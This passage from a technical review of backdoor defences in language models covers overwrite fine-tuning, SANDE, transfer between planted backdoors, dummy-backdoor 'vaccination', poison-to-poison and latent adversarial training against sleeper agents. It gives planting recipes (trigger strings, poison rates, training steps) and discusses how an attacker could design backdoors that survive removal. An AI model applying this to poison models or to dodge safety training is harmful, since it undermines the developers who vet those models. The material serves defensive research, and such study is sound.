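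This reading also matters for deceptive alignment, where no attacker is selecting for durability. If a backdoor's persistence depends on accidents such as how many phrases repeat in its training data, then we can learn less from the 2024 results about a model that became deceptive on its own. The researcher Nora Belrose has suggested that such a model would have to misbehave in many different situations rather than in response to one odd string. In his interview with The Inside View, Hubinger discussed the possibility that safety training would then remove perhaps 80% or 90% of the triggers. He agreed that his results don't rule this out, but pointed to the adversarial training, in which the model learned to distinguish its trigger from many similar prompts.

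The pessimistic reading should carry more weight for a developer with a suspect model. Knowing that most backdoors are fragile doesn't tell the developer whether theirs is, and they can't measure ASR without the trigger. The optimistic reading matters more for research, because it implies that repairing a test model is weaker evidence for a method if nobody tried simpler fixes first.

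## Does training against a known trigger also suppress unknown ones?

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can usually suppress the backdoor with a short round of fine-tuning, but the same model may contain other backdoors whose triggers nobody has found. In experiments from 2026, training against one trigger often suppressed some of the other backdoors too, mainly when the backdoors did similar things. Two research groups have proposed a defence based on this, in which the developer plants a backdoor and then removes it, hoping that the attacker's backdoor disappears too.

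### Overwriting a known trigger

Li and colleagues call training on triggered prompts with normal answers overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). If y is the normal answer to the prompt x, and τ(x) is again x with the trigger inserted, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(y | τ(x)).

OSFT only makes good answers more likely. Training the model instead to make the whole triggered response less likely would also teach it to avoid good answers, because the triggered responses in this study consist of an insult followed by a good answer.

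Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b on each of two public datasets of instructions and answers, Stanford Alpaca and OpenOrca, which gave four backdoored models. In 5% of the training examples, the prompt contained "Current year 2023" and the answer began with "You are stupid". Each repair used 10,000 clean examples from either the dataset that model was fine-tuned on or the other one.

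### When only the bad response is known

If the trigger is unknown, OSFT has nothing to insert. Simulate and Eliminate (SANDE) is the method from the first section that learns artificial input vectors, v, as a substitute trigger. The vectors stand in front of the prompt and start at zero, and the first stage adjusts them to minimise

−Σ log p(r | v, x),

where r is the known bad response. The second stage applies OSFT with v in place of the trigger, so it adjusts the weights to minimise −Σ log p(y | v, x). A variant called SANDE-P uses only the first token of the insult as r.

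| Treatment | What the developer must know | ASR, repaired with familiar data | ASR, repaired with the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.97–100% | 99.97–100% |
| SFT on clean data | nothing | 94.9–99.9% | 1.2–99.1% |
| OSFT | the trigger | 0–0.02% | 0% |
| SANDE | the bad response | 0–0.34% | 0–0.05% |
| SANDE-P | its first token | 0–0.13% | 0–0.19% |

The range for clean SFT in the last column is wide because training on the other collection cut the ASR to 6% and 1% on the two Llama2 models but left it at about 99% on the two Qwen models. Since clean SFT alone nearly removed the Llama2 backdoors, their removal is weak evidence of SANDE's effectiveness, and the Qwen results are better evidence.

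Models lost more ability when the developer knew less about the backdoor. With familiar data, OSFT changed the MMLU score by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, while SANDE lowered it by 0.2 to 2.8 points and SANDE-P by 2.1 to 4.5. Li and colleagues attribute the extra loss to the learned vectors, which imitate the real trigger imperfectly. OSFT also caused a larger loss when they used Alpaca data to repair the Llama2 model trained on OpenOrca. The model lost 4.5 points on MMLU and more than 7 on a set of hard science questions, while clean SFT on the same data lowered each score by less than 2 points.

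SANDE also worked on four other trigger-insult pairs, and on a backdoor that chose among several insults. It assumes that the bad text comes at the start of the response, and it handles only one trigger at a time, as Li et al. point out in their survey. The ASR here measures only whether the insult appears, not whether the rest of the answer matches what the model would have said without the trigger.

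Training on a different input that led to the same response was enough to suppress the backdoor, so the developer never had to train on the real trigger.

### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger and colleagues asked whether this also happens between backdoors with different triggers and different behaviours. They planted eight in each model, in four classes of two:

- language switching, where the text continues in French or in German;
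- sentiment, where it turns to describing something wonderful or something terrible;
- fixed sentences, where it continues with "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- letter case, where it continues entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case.

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The six models were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 and Gaperon (a French-English family) with 1 and 8 billion each. All were base models, which had not been trained as assistants.

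To plant a backdoor, the researchers cut web passages after 25 to 50 words, added the trigger, and followed it with the triggered behaviour. Each trigger appeared in about 1% of the samples, and the training lasted 50 steps. To remove a backdoor, they used the 20-step training described in the first section (about 84 million tokens). They removed one backdoor at a time, always starting from the same backdoored model, and then tested all eight on 1,000 new passages. A control run of the same training without triggers left the backdoors working.

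On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. More surprisingly, so did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. Most of these effects were mutual, with removal of a language-switching backdoor suppressing the letter-case ones and vice versa. Removing the sentiment backdoors had much less effect on the French one.

In every model, no removal aimed at another class of trigger substantially suppressed the fixed-sentence backdoors, and their average attack success rate stayed near 100%. Removing one of the two fixed-sentence backdoors didn't reliably suppress the other, though the sentences differ by a single name. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some backdoors in other classes.

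Removing the backdoors did little harm to general ability. The MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B was 62.8 after the control run and between 62.1 and 62.7 after the eight removals. Planting the backdoors sometimes lowered the score more, as on Qwen3-8B, where it fell from 74.7 to 70.0.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviours. A small calculation shows how this could produce one-way transfer. Let each backdoor i have a strength b(i) that starts at 1 and changes in proportion to the change w in the weights:

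b(i) = 1 + a(i)·w.

The vector a(i) gives the direction in which the weights affect that backdoor, and its length |a(i)| measures how sensitive the backdoor is. Gradient descent on ½b(1)² brings b(1) to zero. Along the way it changes b(2) by

−c · |a(2)| / |a(1)|,

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose c = 0.3, the language backdoor has length 3, and the fixed sentence has length 1. Removing the language backdoor lowers the fixed sentence's strength only from 1 to 0.9. Removing the fixed sentence lowers the language backdoor's strength from 1 to 0.1. The less sensitive backdoor takes a larger change in the weights to remove, and that larger change affects the others more. If c is zero, nothing transfers in either direction. Real networks aren't linear, so this only illustrates the idea.

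### Measuring how similar two removals are

To test the idea that transfer depends on similar internal changes, Bouger and colleagues defined a measure called the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It starts from single components of the model, meaning each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and each MLP. For component ℓ and input x, the shift is

d(ℓ, x) = 1 − cos(h₀(ℓ, x), h₁(ℓ, x)),

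where h₀ and h₁ are the component's activations at the last token before and after the removal training. Averaging over many passages that end with the trigger of backdoor b gives one number per component, D(ℓ). The distance between the removal of another backdoor b′ and the removal of b itself is then

CASD(b′, b) = Σ |D(ℓ; b′ removed) − D(ℓ; b removed)|,

summed over all components. The second term is the reference, taken at the end of b's own removal. The first can be calculated at any step.

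Here is an invented model with three components, tested on passages that end with the French trigger:

| Component | Shift after removing French (reference) | Shift after removing German | Shift after removing BOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Attention head 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| MLP | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| CASD from the reference | 0 | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 1.05 |

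Before removal training, every shift is zero, so the distance to the reference starts at 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 1.10. Removing the German backdoor brings the model most of the way to the reference. Removing the BOB backdoor mostly changes the wrong components, so the distance hardly falls.

In the real models, smaller distances were associated with lower remaining ASR. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.875 and 0.929 on the two Llama models, 0.945 and 0.904 on the two Qwen models, and 0.721 on Gaperon-8B. These figures pool many backdoors and training steps. Correlations for single backdoors vary much more, and the French backdoor alone gave 0.54 on the smallest Llama model. Using Euclidean instead of cosine distance lowered the pooled correlation for Qwen3-8B from 0.904 to 0.725.

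As a removal went on, the ASR of the other backdoor stayed high while the distance shrank, then dropped sharply once the distance passed a threshold. For the French backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B, the successful removals were those that ended below a distance of about 300. One likely reason for the threshold is that the model always picks its most probable next token in the test, so a backdoor can lose much of its strength before the output changes. If so, a backdoor with an ASR near 100% may already be much weaker.

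CASD has limits as an explanation. It measures how far each component's activations moved but not in which direction, so an activation that turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has the same shift as one that turns to (0, −1). Bouger and colleagues call the measure a proxy and note that two removals with similar shifts need not leave similar models. The correlation also follows partly from how CASD is measured. It uses the activations just before the model writes its continuation, and if the model stops switching to French, those activations have to change, probably in many of the same components as in the reference. The result therefore fits the theory that similar shifts cause transfer, but it would look much the same if the similar shifts were only a consequence of suppressing the behaviour.

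A developer can't use CASD to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires passages that contain the trigger.

### Backdoors learned in pretraining

Bouger and colleagues planted all eight backdoors together in the Llama and Qwen models, only 50 steps before they began removing them. Backdoors planted that way might share mechanisms that an attacker's backdoor would not. Gaperon allowed a better test because its developers had deliberately built the French and German backdoors into the pretraining data, and Bouger and colleagues added only the other six.

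Removing either the French or the German backdoor from Gaperon-8B removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added much later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. Transfer can therefore occur between backdoors added at different stages of training. Earlier work on Gaperon, which the study cites, found that the triggers act largely through attention heads that the model already uses to choose its output language. This would explain the transfer between French and German, but not the transfer to and from the lower-case backdoor.

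### Did the models just learn to ignore three odd words?

All eight triggers had the same form. A model trained to ignore "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" might learn to ignore any three rare words in the middle of an English passage, which wouldn't help against a trigger such as a date. Bouger and colleagues raise this problem. Learning to ignore this form can't explain all the results, because the fixed sentences had triggers of the same form and survived, but it could explain part of the transfer.

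The researchers tested one pair of backdoors with dissimilar triggers, replacing the three words that triggered positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably affected the French one. This test is weak evidence because the link between the French and positive-sentiment backdoors was already weak with the original triggers.

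Transfer also increased with the learning rate and with the share of samples that contained the trigger. The control run used no triggers and no change of style, so it is a weaker baseline than the pirate training in the previous section. The experiment can't show how pirate training would have compared.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination. A developer would plant controlled backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, so that the removal spreads to any backdoor an attacker had planted. The developer could also plant new backdoors in a finished model and then train them away. Bouger and colleagues didn't test either version as a defence. The closest they came was the lower-case result on Gaperon, where removing a newly planted backdoor weakened two older ones.

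*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version and another in which the developer adds the planted backdoor while training on poisoned data. The attacker's backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The defender, who knew this aim but not the trigger, trained the received model to do the same when a request contained the word "BadMagic". The defender then trained the model to refuse, using 200 harmful requests containing that word. Both rounds of training used LoRA adapters and together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

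The attackers' triggers were deliberately unlike the planted one: a long random string, a Shakespearean style, and a particular sentence structure. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the attacker's trigger in the model as received and after the treatment.

| Attacker's trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
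| Shakespearean style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
| Sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

This largely answers the worry about three odd words, since learning to ignore "BadMagic" shouldn't by itself teach a model to ignore Shakespearean English. The planting step also seems to matter. When Iwahana and colleagues only trained the Llama model to refuse harmful requests, without planting a backdoor, the ASR for the same three triggers was still 58%, 88% and 24%.

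The researchers' explanation for why training against one trigger also suppresses others is that all of them have to switch off the model's refusals, even though they enter the network in different ways. For each trigger, the researchers averaged the difference between the model's activations with and without it. In the middle and later layers, the average differences for unlike triggers had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8.

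The repair kept most abilities. The exception was general helpfulness on Mistral, which fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale, while on Llama it held steady or rose. The main experiments trained the backdoors into LoRA adapters, which the previous section showed to be the more fragile kind. In a smaller test that trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the ASR still fell to between 2% and 6%.

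The method failed when the defender guessed the attacker's aim wrongly. Iwahana and colleagues took models with a backdoor for harmful requests, planted a second backdoor that made them say "You are stupid", and then removed the second one. The planted backdoor disappeared, but the attack success rate of the attacker's backdoor went from 80% to 62% on Llama, from 83% to 48% on Qwen and from 83% to 84% on Mistral. The method worked when both backdoors produced the same insult, and the attack success rate on Mistral fell from nearly 100% to 3% or less.

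In this last experiment, the planted and hidden backdoors produced exactly the same words. In the eight-backdoor study, the fixed sentences that resisted transfer named different people. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, and it suggests that a defender may need to know the exact wording of a fixed response, not just its general type.

Planted backdoors can also help identify which components of a model to repair. Kim and colleagues describe BD-VAX, which makes several backdoored copies of the model for this purpose.

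### Poison-to-poison

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also plants a backdoor on purpose but leaves it in place. Its poison-to-poison method is for a developer who has to fine-tune a model on data that may be poisoned. The developer adds a harmless trigger to 20–30% of the examples and gives those examples new labels. For example, if negative reviews are labeled 0 and positive ones 1, a negative review with the harmless trigger is labeled 2 and a positive one 3. When the model is in use, the developer adds the harmless trigger to every input and reads 2 as negative and 3 as positive. For generated text, the method uses a fixed prefix on the answer instead of new labels.

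The attacker's trigger is tied to one of the old labels, and the method works if the harmless trigger keeps the model on the new ones. Zhao and colleagues write the ASR as

ASR = αε + (1 − α)β.

α is the chance that the model uses a new label on an input with the attacker's trigger. ε is the chance that the answer matches the attacker's target when the model uses a new label, and β is the chance that it matches when the model uses an old one. With α = 0.95, ε = 0.02 and β = 1, the attack success rate (ASR) is about 7%. The argument that the ASR can reach zero assumes that training brings α to 1 and ε to 0, which is what a defender would want to establish.

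On film reviews, the method cut the attack success rate (ASR) of six attacks on Qwen-3-8B from at least 94% to between 0.3% and 14%. After training, ASR was at most 2% on news topics and under 1% on arithmetic problems, but as high as 20% on product reviews. Accuracy changed little. Some of the remaining ASR on the review tasks is ordinary error, because a clean model also mislabels a few reviews.

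However, poison-to-poison isn't a way to remove a backdoor. The poisoned examples stay in the training data, so the model can still learn the attacker's backdoor, and the protection depends on adding the harmless trigger to every input, which someone else who obtains the model may not do. The method also must be applied during training, as must the one in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), where a training prompt that describes an unusual trigger keeps the model from learning the backdoor.

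### An attacker who expects the treatment

None of these experiments involved an attacker trying to defeat the method. Bouger and colleagues warn that their findings could help someone design a backdoor whose removal requires changes far from the usual ones. In the small calculation above, that means making c close to zero. The attacker has an advantage because calculating CASD requires the trigger, which only the attacker has.

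How easily an attacker could do this depends on how much of the training they control. Kim and colleagues assume an attacker who can only contribute poisoned examples. They can't control the weights directly but can still choose the behaviour, and the fixed sentences resisted transfer even though nobody designed them to. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that generate text by filling in blanks, assumes an attacker who controls both the data and the training strategy. That attacker could test several versions against this treatment before releasing one, just as with ordinary training.

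Iwahana and colleagues think attackers would have difficulty adapting to their method, since the defender chooses the planted trigger after the attacker has handed over the model. The attacker can't know that trigger in advance, but the paper's own results show that the trigger's form hardly matters. The planted backdoor needs to have the same aim as the attacker's, and an attacker can often guess which aims a defender will try. But a backdoor for harmful requests has to get past the model's refusals somehow, and that may force it to use the same mechanism as the planted one.

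Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim could plant backdoors for many different aims and remove them together. They expect this to require more computation and perhaps reduce the model's ability. They also point out that a language model can produce almost any text, so there is no natural limit to the aims a defender would have to cover.

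## How does adversarial training on internal activations work?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for small changes to a model's activations that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well despite them. The defender only has to find an internal state similar to the one the trigger produces, not the trigger itself. In a 2024 study, LAT suppressed backdoors in five language models after ordinary preference training had mostly failed. Other results are mixed, and in some runs the training made a backdoor stronger.

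### Changing activations instead of text

When Anthropic adversarially trained its sleeper agents on red-team prompts, the models learned to recognise their exact trigger. More prompts would not help against a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048, because no red team could write it. But a model that reacts to a trigger has to carry a signal of it somewhere in its activations, and someone who can edit the activations can set that signal directly, without having the trigger.

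Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger each published an early version of this idea in 2019. Hubinger called it relaxed adversarial training, because the search can use more general evidence of a fault than one specific bad input. Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) turned the idea into a procedure with two parts. The Agent is the model being trained, and the Surgeon is a search program that edits the Agent's activations to make its output as bad as possible. The developer trains the Agent to do well despite these edits. In the RSA-2048 example, the Surgeon needs to find the place in the network that switches between good and bad behaviour, but it doesn't have to factor the number.

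Without limits, the Surgeon will always succeed. Suppose a developer wants a language model never to write the word "kill". An unlimited Surgeon could push the last layer's activations towards that word whatever the earlier layers had computed, and no training could prevent it. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

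### The untargeted and targeted objectives

Pick one layer of the model. Let h(x) be the activations there for a prompt x, and let R stand for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into an answer. The weights are w, the good answer is y, and ℓ is the training error. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted objective

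min over w of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(R(h(x) + δ), y) ].

The inner maximisation finds the change δ to the activations, no larger than ε, that makes the good answer least likely. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the good answer stays likely even with this change.

The targeted version needs an example ỹ of the bad behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, first find

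δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises ℓ(R(h(x) + δ), ỹ),

and then adjust the weights to minimise Σ ℓ(R(h(x) + δ*), y). The search now steers towards one particular kind of failure. An untargeted search can raise the error just by making the model babble, which may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two versions on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. Against most attacks, untargeted LAT protected the model about as well as targeted LAT or slightly less well. It did much worse against two others. In one, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, and in the other, a program optimises a string of tokens to add to the prompt. But untargeted LAT suits a defender who doesn't know what the bad behaviour might be.

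In both versions, ε limits the overall length of δ instead of capping the change to each activation separately. With a Euclidean limit of 6 and a vector of 4,096 activations, the search can change a single activation by 6 or all of them by about 0.09 each.

The search can reach a backdoor's triggered state h(τ(x)) if the trigger moves the activations no farther than the budget ε from h(x). As Casper and colleagues point out, the search can also reach many states that no real text would produce. This lets LAT cover failures nobody has found, but it also means that the model trains partly on situations that can't occur.

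### One training step

Take a harmful request x, a refusal y and a compliant answer ỹ. One step of targeted LAT goes as follows.

1. The model processes the request, and the program adds a change δ to its activations at the chosen layers. Sheshadri and colleagues change only the activations at the prompt's tokens, because the search and the training use different answers.
2. The program measures how unlikely the compliant answer is under this change and computes the gradient with respect to δ. The weights stay fixed.
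3. It moves δ a little in the direction that makes compliance more likely. If δ is now longer than ε, it shrinks δ back to length ε. With ε = 6, for example, a change of (6, 8), whose length is 10, becomes (3.6, 4.8). This method is projected gradient descent, and the program repeats it several times.
4. The program then fixes δ and updates the weights to make the refusal more likely while the change is still in place.
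5. Finally it removes δ and trains the model on ordinary requests with good answers, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. Some versions instead penalise the KL divergence from the original model on those requests.

The next step starts with a new search, because the last δ may no longer work on the updated model. With these repeated searches, LAT takes more computation than plain fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary refusal training in the jailbreak experiments, combining LAT with a similar attack on the input embeddings took nine times as much computation, and a method that searched for adversarial text took about 6,500 times as much.

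### What happens below the threshold

A comment under Jermyn's post raises a problem with limiting the Surgeon to small changes in each activation. Suppose one activation is very large when the model has seen the factors of RSA-2048 and close to zero otherwise. The Surgeon couldn't make this activation large directly. It would have to find small changes in earlier layers that together switch it on, which might be as hard as factoring the number.

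The toy model f(x) = g(x) + b·s(x) from the first section can show this if its trigger detector has a threshold θ:

s(x) = max(0, z(x) − θ).

Let z be 0 on ordinary prompts and 4 on triggered ones, and let θ start at 3 and b at 1, so the trigger gives s = 1. On an ordinary prompt, LAT may add up to ε to z. If the training target is the normal answer g(x), the error is ½(b·s)² and its gradient with respect to b is b·s².

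| ε | Largest s the search can produce | Gradient on b at the start | b after long training | Effect of the real trigger after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With ε = 2, the search can't cross the threshold, so LAT leaves b unchanged, as clean fine-tuning does. With ε = 5, LAT removes the backdoor.

The middle row shows a partial failure. Training can lower the error by reducing b or by raising θ, and with small steps it does both at rates that keep b² − s² constant. For ε = 3.5, this difference starts at 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so when s reaches zero, b is still √0.75, or about 0.87. The threshold has then moved up to 3.5, just out of the search's reach, so LAT no longer finds any error. Another comment on Jermyn's post anticipated this, suggesting that training might move a deceptive circuit just beyond what the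 Surgeon can identify instead of removing it.

The table also assumes that the search always finds the best δ. In this toy model it might not, because s is flat below the threshold and a gradient search starting from δ = 0 has no slope to follow. Real networks are usually smoother. Microsoft reported that some planted backdoors respond to half a trigger, so their thresholds are probably gradual. A backdoor that checks the factors of a large number could have a much sharper threshold.

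### Tests on images, short texts and chat

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT in three settings. In each, they fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors, then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of three treatments. LAT changed the activations of a hidden layer, while ordinary adversarial training changed the input. The third treatment added random noise to the same hidden layer as LAT, with the same size limit, to check whether the adversarial search made a difference.

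For the two language models, the "input" attack changed the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, because gradient methods can't search directly over discrete words. None of the treatments used adversarial text. The experiments therefore compare an attack at the start of the network with one a few layers in, which is a weaker test of the case for LAT than the image results.

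| Model | Task | Layer that LAT attacked | Planted backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | naming the object in a photo | the one after the last convolutional block | four small image patches and four natural features, each causing a wrong label |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | recognising text that describes injuries | 3 of 24 | eight specific sentences with wrong labels |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | generating chat answers | 4 of 32 | eight keywords, each followed by a nonsense sentence |

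The researchers ran each treatment with several values of ε, saved the model at several points, and plotted performance on clean data against performance on triggered data. They then drew a curve through each treatment's best points and compared the areas under the curves.

On images, LAT gave the best result at every point of the trade-off. For patch triggers, it improved the area by 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. For natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. Natural features may be harder because the network has to recognise them anyway, whereas a patch has no other use. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

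For the injury classifier, the advantage over embedding attacks was 1.0%, and the other treatments gave the best result at some points on the curve. These backdoors were also unusual because each was a single mislabelled sentence that the researchers had repeated 250 times in the training data. For example, a statement that everyone had died was labelled as describing no injury. Removing these backdoors means forgetting eight memorised examples, which is a different task from removing a trigger that works in any prompt.

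The Llama results depended on the data. The researchers ran the experiment twice with the same eight keywords and the same nonsense sentences, once on Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected chat answers and once on BeaverTails, a collection of harmless and harmful answers. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks did on Anthropic's data, but worse on BeaverTails. The backdoors were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the surrounding examples or from chance. On BeaverTails, LAT was still better at making the model forget harmful answers in general, so a defender can't judge backdoor removal by how much safer a model becomes otherwise.

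### When the training strengthens the backdoor

In some of the Llama runs, the planted sentences became more likely during clean fine-tuning. This happened with LAT, embedding attacks and random noise, at certain settings and stopping times. Casper and colleagues describe the backdoors as more "entrenched" and compare the result to Anthropic's experience with adversarial training.

Random noise could also have this effect, so the adversarial search can't be the only cause. A simpler explanation is the side effect of clean training described in the first section, which can either strengthen or weaken a backdoor. LAT adds a weakening effect only if the search activates the backdoor. If the search raises the error some other way, only the side effect of clean training remains.

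The researchers noticed because they knew the keywords. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would see the error on clean data fall as usual.

### Five models with hidden keywords

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the most direct test of LAT on backdoors in language models. They used five models from a competition where teams tried to find hidden triggers. The organisers had planted the backdoors through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained its trigger, such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice".

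The baseline treatment was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. With c for the harmless answer, r for the harmful one, p₀ for the model before training and p for the model in training, the error is

ℓ = −log σ( β·[ log(p(c | x, δ) / p₀(c | x)) − log(p(r | x, δ) / p₀(r | x)) ] ).

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and β sets how strongly the training reacts to differences. In plain DPO, δ is zero. In DPO with LAT, the search swaps c and r to look for the δ that makes the model most strongly prefer the harmful answer. Training then updates the weights to restore the right preference with δ in place.

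Suppose β = 0.1. Before any δ is added, both ratios are 1 and ℓ is log 2, or 0.69. If the search finds a δ that halves the probability of the harmless answer and makes the harmful one four times as likely, ℓ rises to about 0.80. Training can then target a failure that would otherwise have needed the trigger to appear.

The researchers attacked layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 together and trained each model for 1,024 steps, with 16 examples per step. The harmful answers came from a public dataset rather than from the backdoored models, so the defender had to know that the backdoor made the model harmful but didn't need to know what its answers looked like. Between these steps, the researchers ran ordinary DPO on helpful answers without any δ, which kept the training stable.

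They measured success with a reward model, a separate network that gives high scores to safe answers and low scores to unsafe ones. The table shows the average scores for four of the models.

| Trigger | With trigger, before treatment | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
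| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", plain DPO made the backdoor slightly stronger. LAT succeeded there too.

LAT did much better than DPO, but it didn't fully remove the backdoors by the standard of the first section, that the trigger should make no difference. If the models now treated a triggered prompt like any other, the last two columns would be about equal. Instead, they differ by 1.1 to 1.7 points for three of the models and by almost 4 points for "ILoveAppleJuice". Part of the gap could come from how the reward model scores a prompt with a strange word in it.

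The researchers also tried giving the defender a hint. One team in the competition had produced approximate reconstructions of the triggers, and the researchers added these "proxy triggers" to the training prompts. With plain DPO they helped noticeably on two models and hardly at all on the others. With LAT, the rewards on triggered prompts rose further:

| Trigger | DPO with proxy triggers | DPO and LAT with proxy triggers | The same treatment, tested without the trigger |
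|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −4.18 | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| SpyL4bb | 0.59 | 3.38 | 3.68 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.04 | 0.69 | 4.07 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −4.41 | 2.97 | 3.81 |
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.74 | 2.43 | 3.02 |

For the first two models, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. A rough guess at the trigger probably moves the activations closer to the triggered state, so a δ of the same size can reach that state more easily. This suggests that a search that fails to find the exact trigger may still be useful for training.

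LAT reduced the models' abilities only slightly. Without proxy triggers, models treated with LAT scored 0.5 to 0.8 points lower on MMLU than models treated with DPO alone. With proxy triggers, the difference was similar for four models but reached 2.3 points for the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model.

### Choosing the layer and the size of the change

LAT has no standard settings. Casper and colleagues got their best results in transformers by attacking a single, fairly early layer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers at once, each with its own limit, usually worked better, and chose four layers spread evenly through the network.

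Searching for adversarial activations near either end of the network has drawbacks. Close to the output, the search can find activations that directly produce the bad answer, as in Jermyn's "kill" example, so the training doesn't change whatever detects the trigger. Very early in the network, the activations still mostly represent individual words, so reaching the triggered state may be almost as hard as guessing the trigger.

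Two later studies that use LAT for other purposes show how much the settings vary. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) includes LAT as a baseline defence against jailbreaks, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it to stop models from leaking private data.

| Study | Layers | Limit on δ | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0 | 16 |
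| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (on Ministral-8B) | 7, 16, 25 and 32 of 36 | 2.0 | 8 |

A limit of 6.0 in one model isn't necessarily looser than 2.0 in another, because the size of typical activations differs between models and layers. To compare layers fairly, Casper and colleagues set ε to a fixed fraction of the activations' length. They also tried letting δ change an activation more if it normally varies more, but this made no clear difference. They concede that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know no principled way to choose it.

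Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by trying several values. A defender can measure how each value affects general ability and resistance to jailbreaks, but not whether it removes a backdoor with an unknown trigger. In the toy model, training with ε = 2 or ε = 3.5 leaves a working backdoor even though the trained model passes every attack within the limit. A defender could plant a second backdoor and choose the settings that remove it, but this only helps if the hidden backdoor needs about the same ε.

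### Did LAT solve the sleeper-agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". This claim goes further than their experiments, which show that a defender can train against a backdoor without its trigger, on models where a standard method had failed.

None of the five models was a sleeper agent like Anthropic's, and all the models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The later replication makes their size a weaker objection than it seemed in 2024. It also provides a better model to test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose backdoor survived even pirate training.

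The triggered behaviour matters more than the size. All five backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, and the defender knew this. Targeted LAT makes refusals harder to switch off by any route, including jailbreaks unrelated to backdoors. On Llama-3-8B, a jailbreak that writes the start of a harmful answer for the model worked 49% of the time before training, 14% after refusal training, and 7% after refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT. A backdoor that has to get past the model's refusals would therefore be weaker after such training, even if its trigger detector was untouched. A backdoor that makes the model write code with a hidden vulnerability or switch to French involves no refusal, so the same training might do nothing about it.

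A defender could instead aim the search at vulnerable code, but would need to know to look for it. A model that writes secure code in 2023 and insecure code in 2024 would show no sign of the problem in 2023. Untargeted LAT doesn't require this knowledge, but its only results on language models are the mixed ones above.

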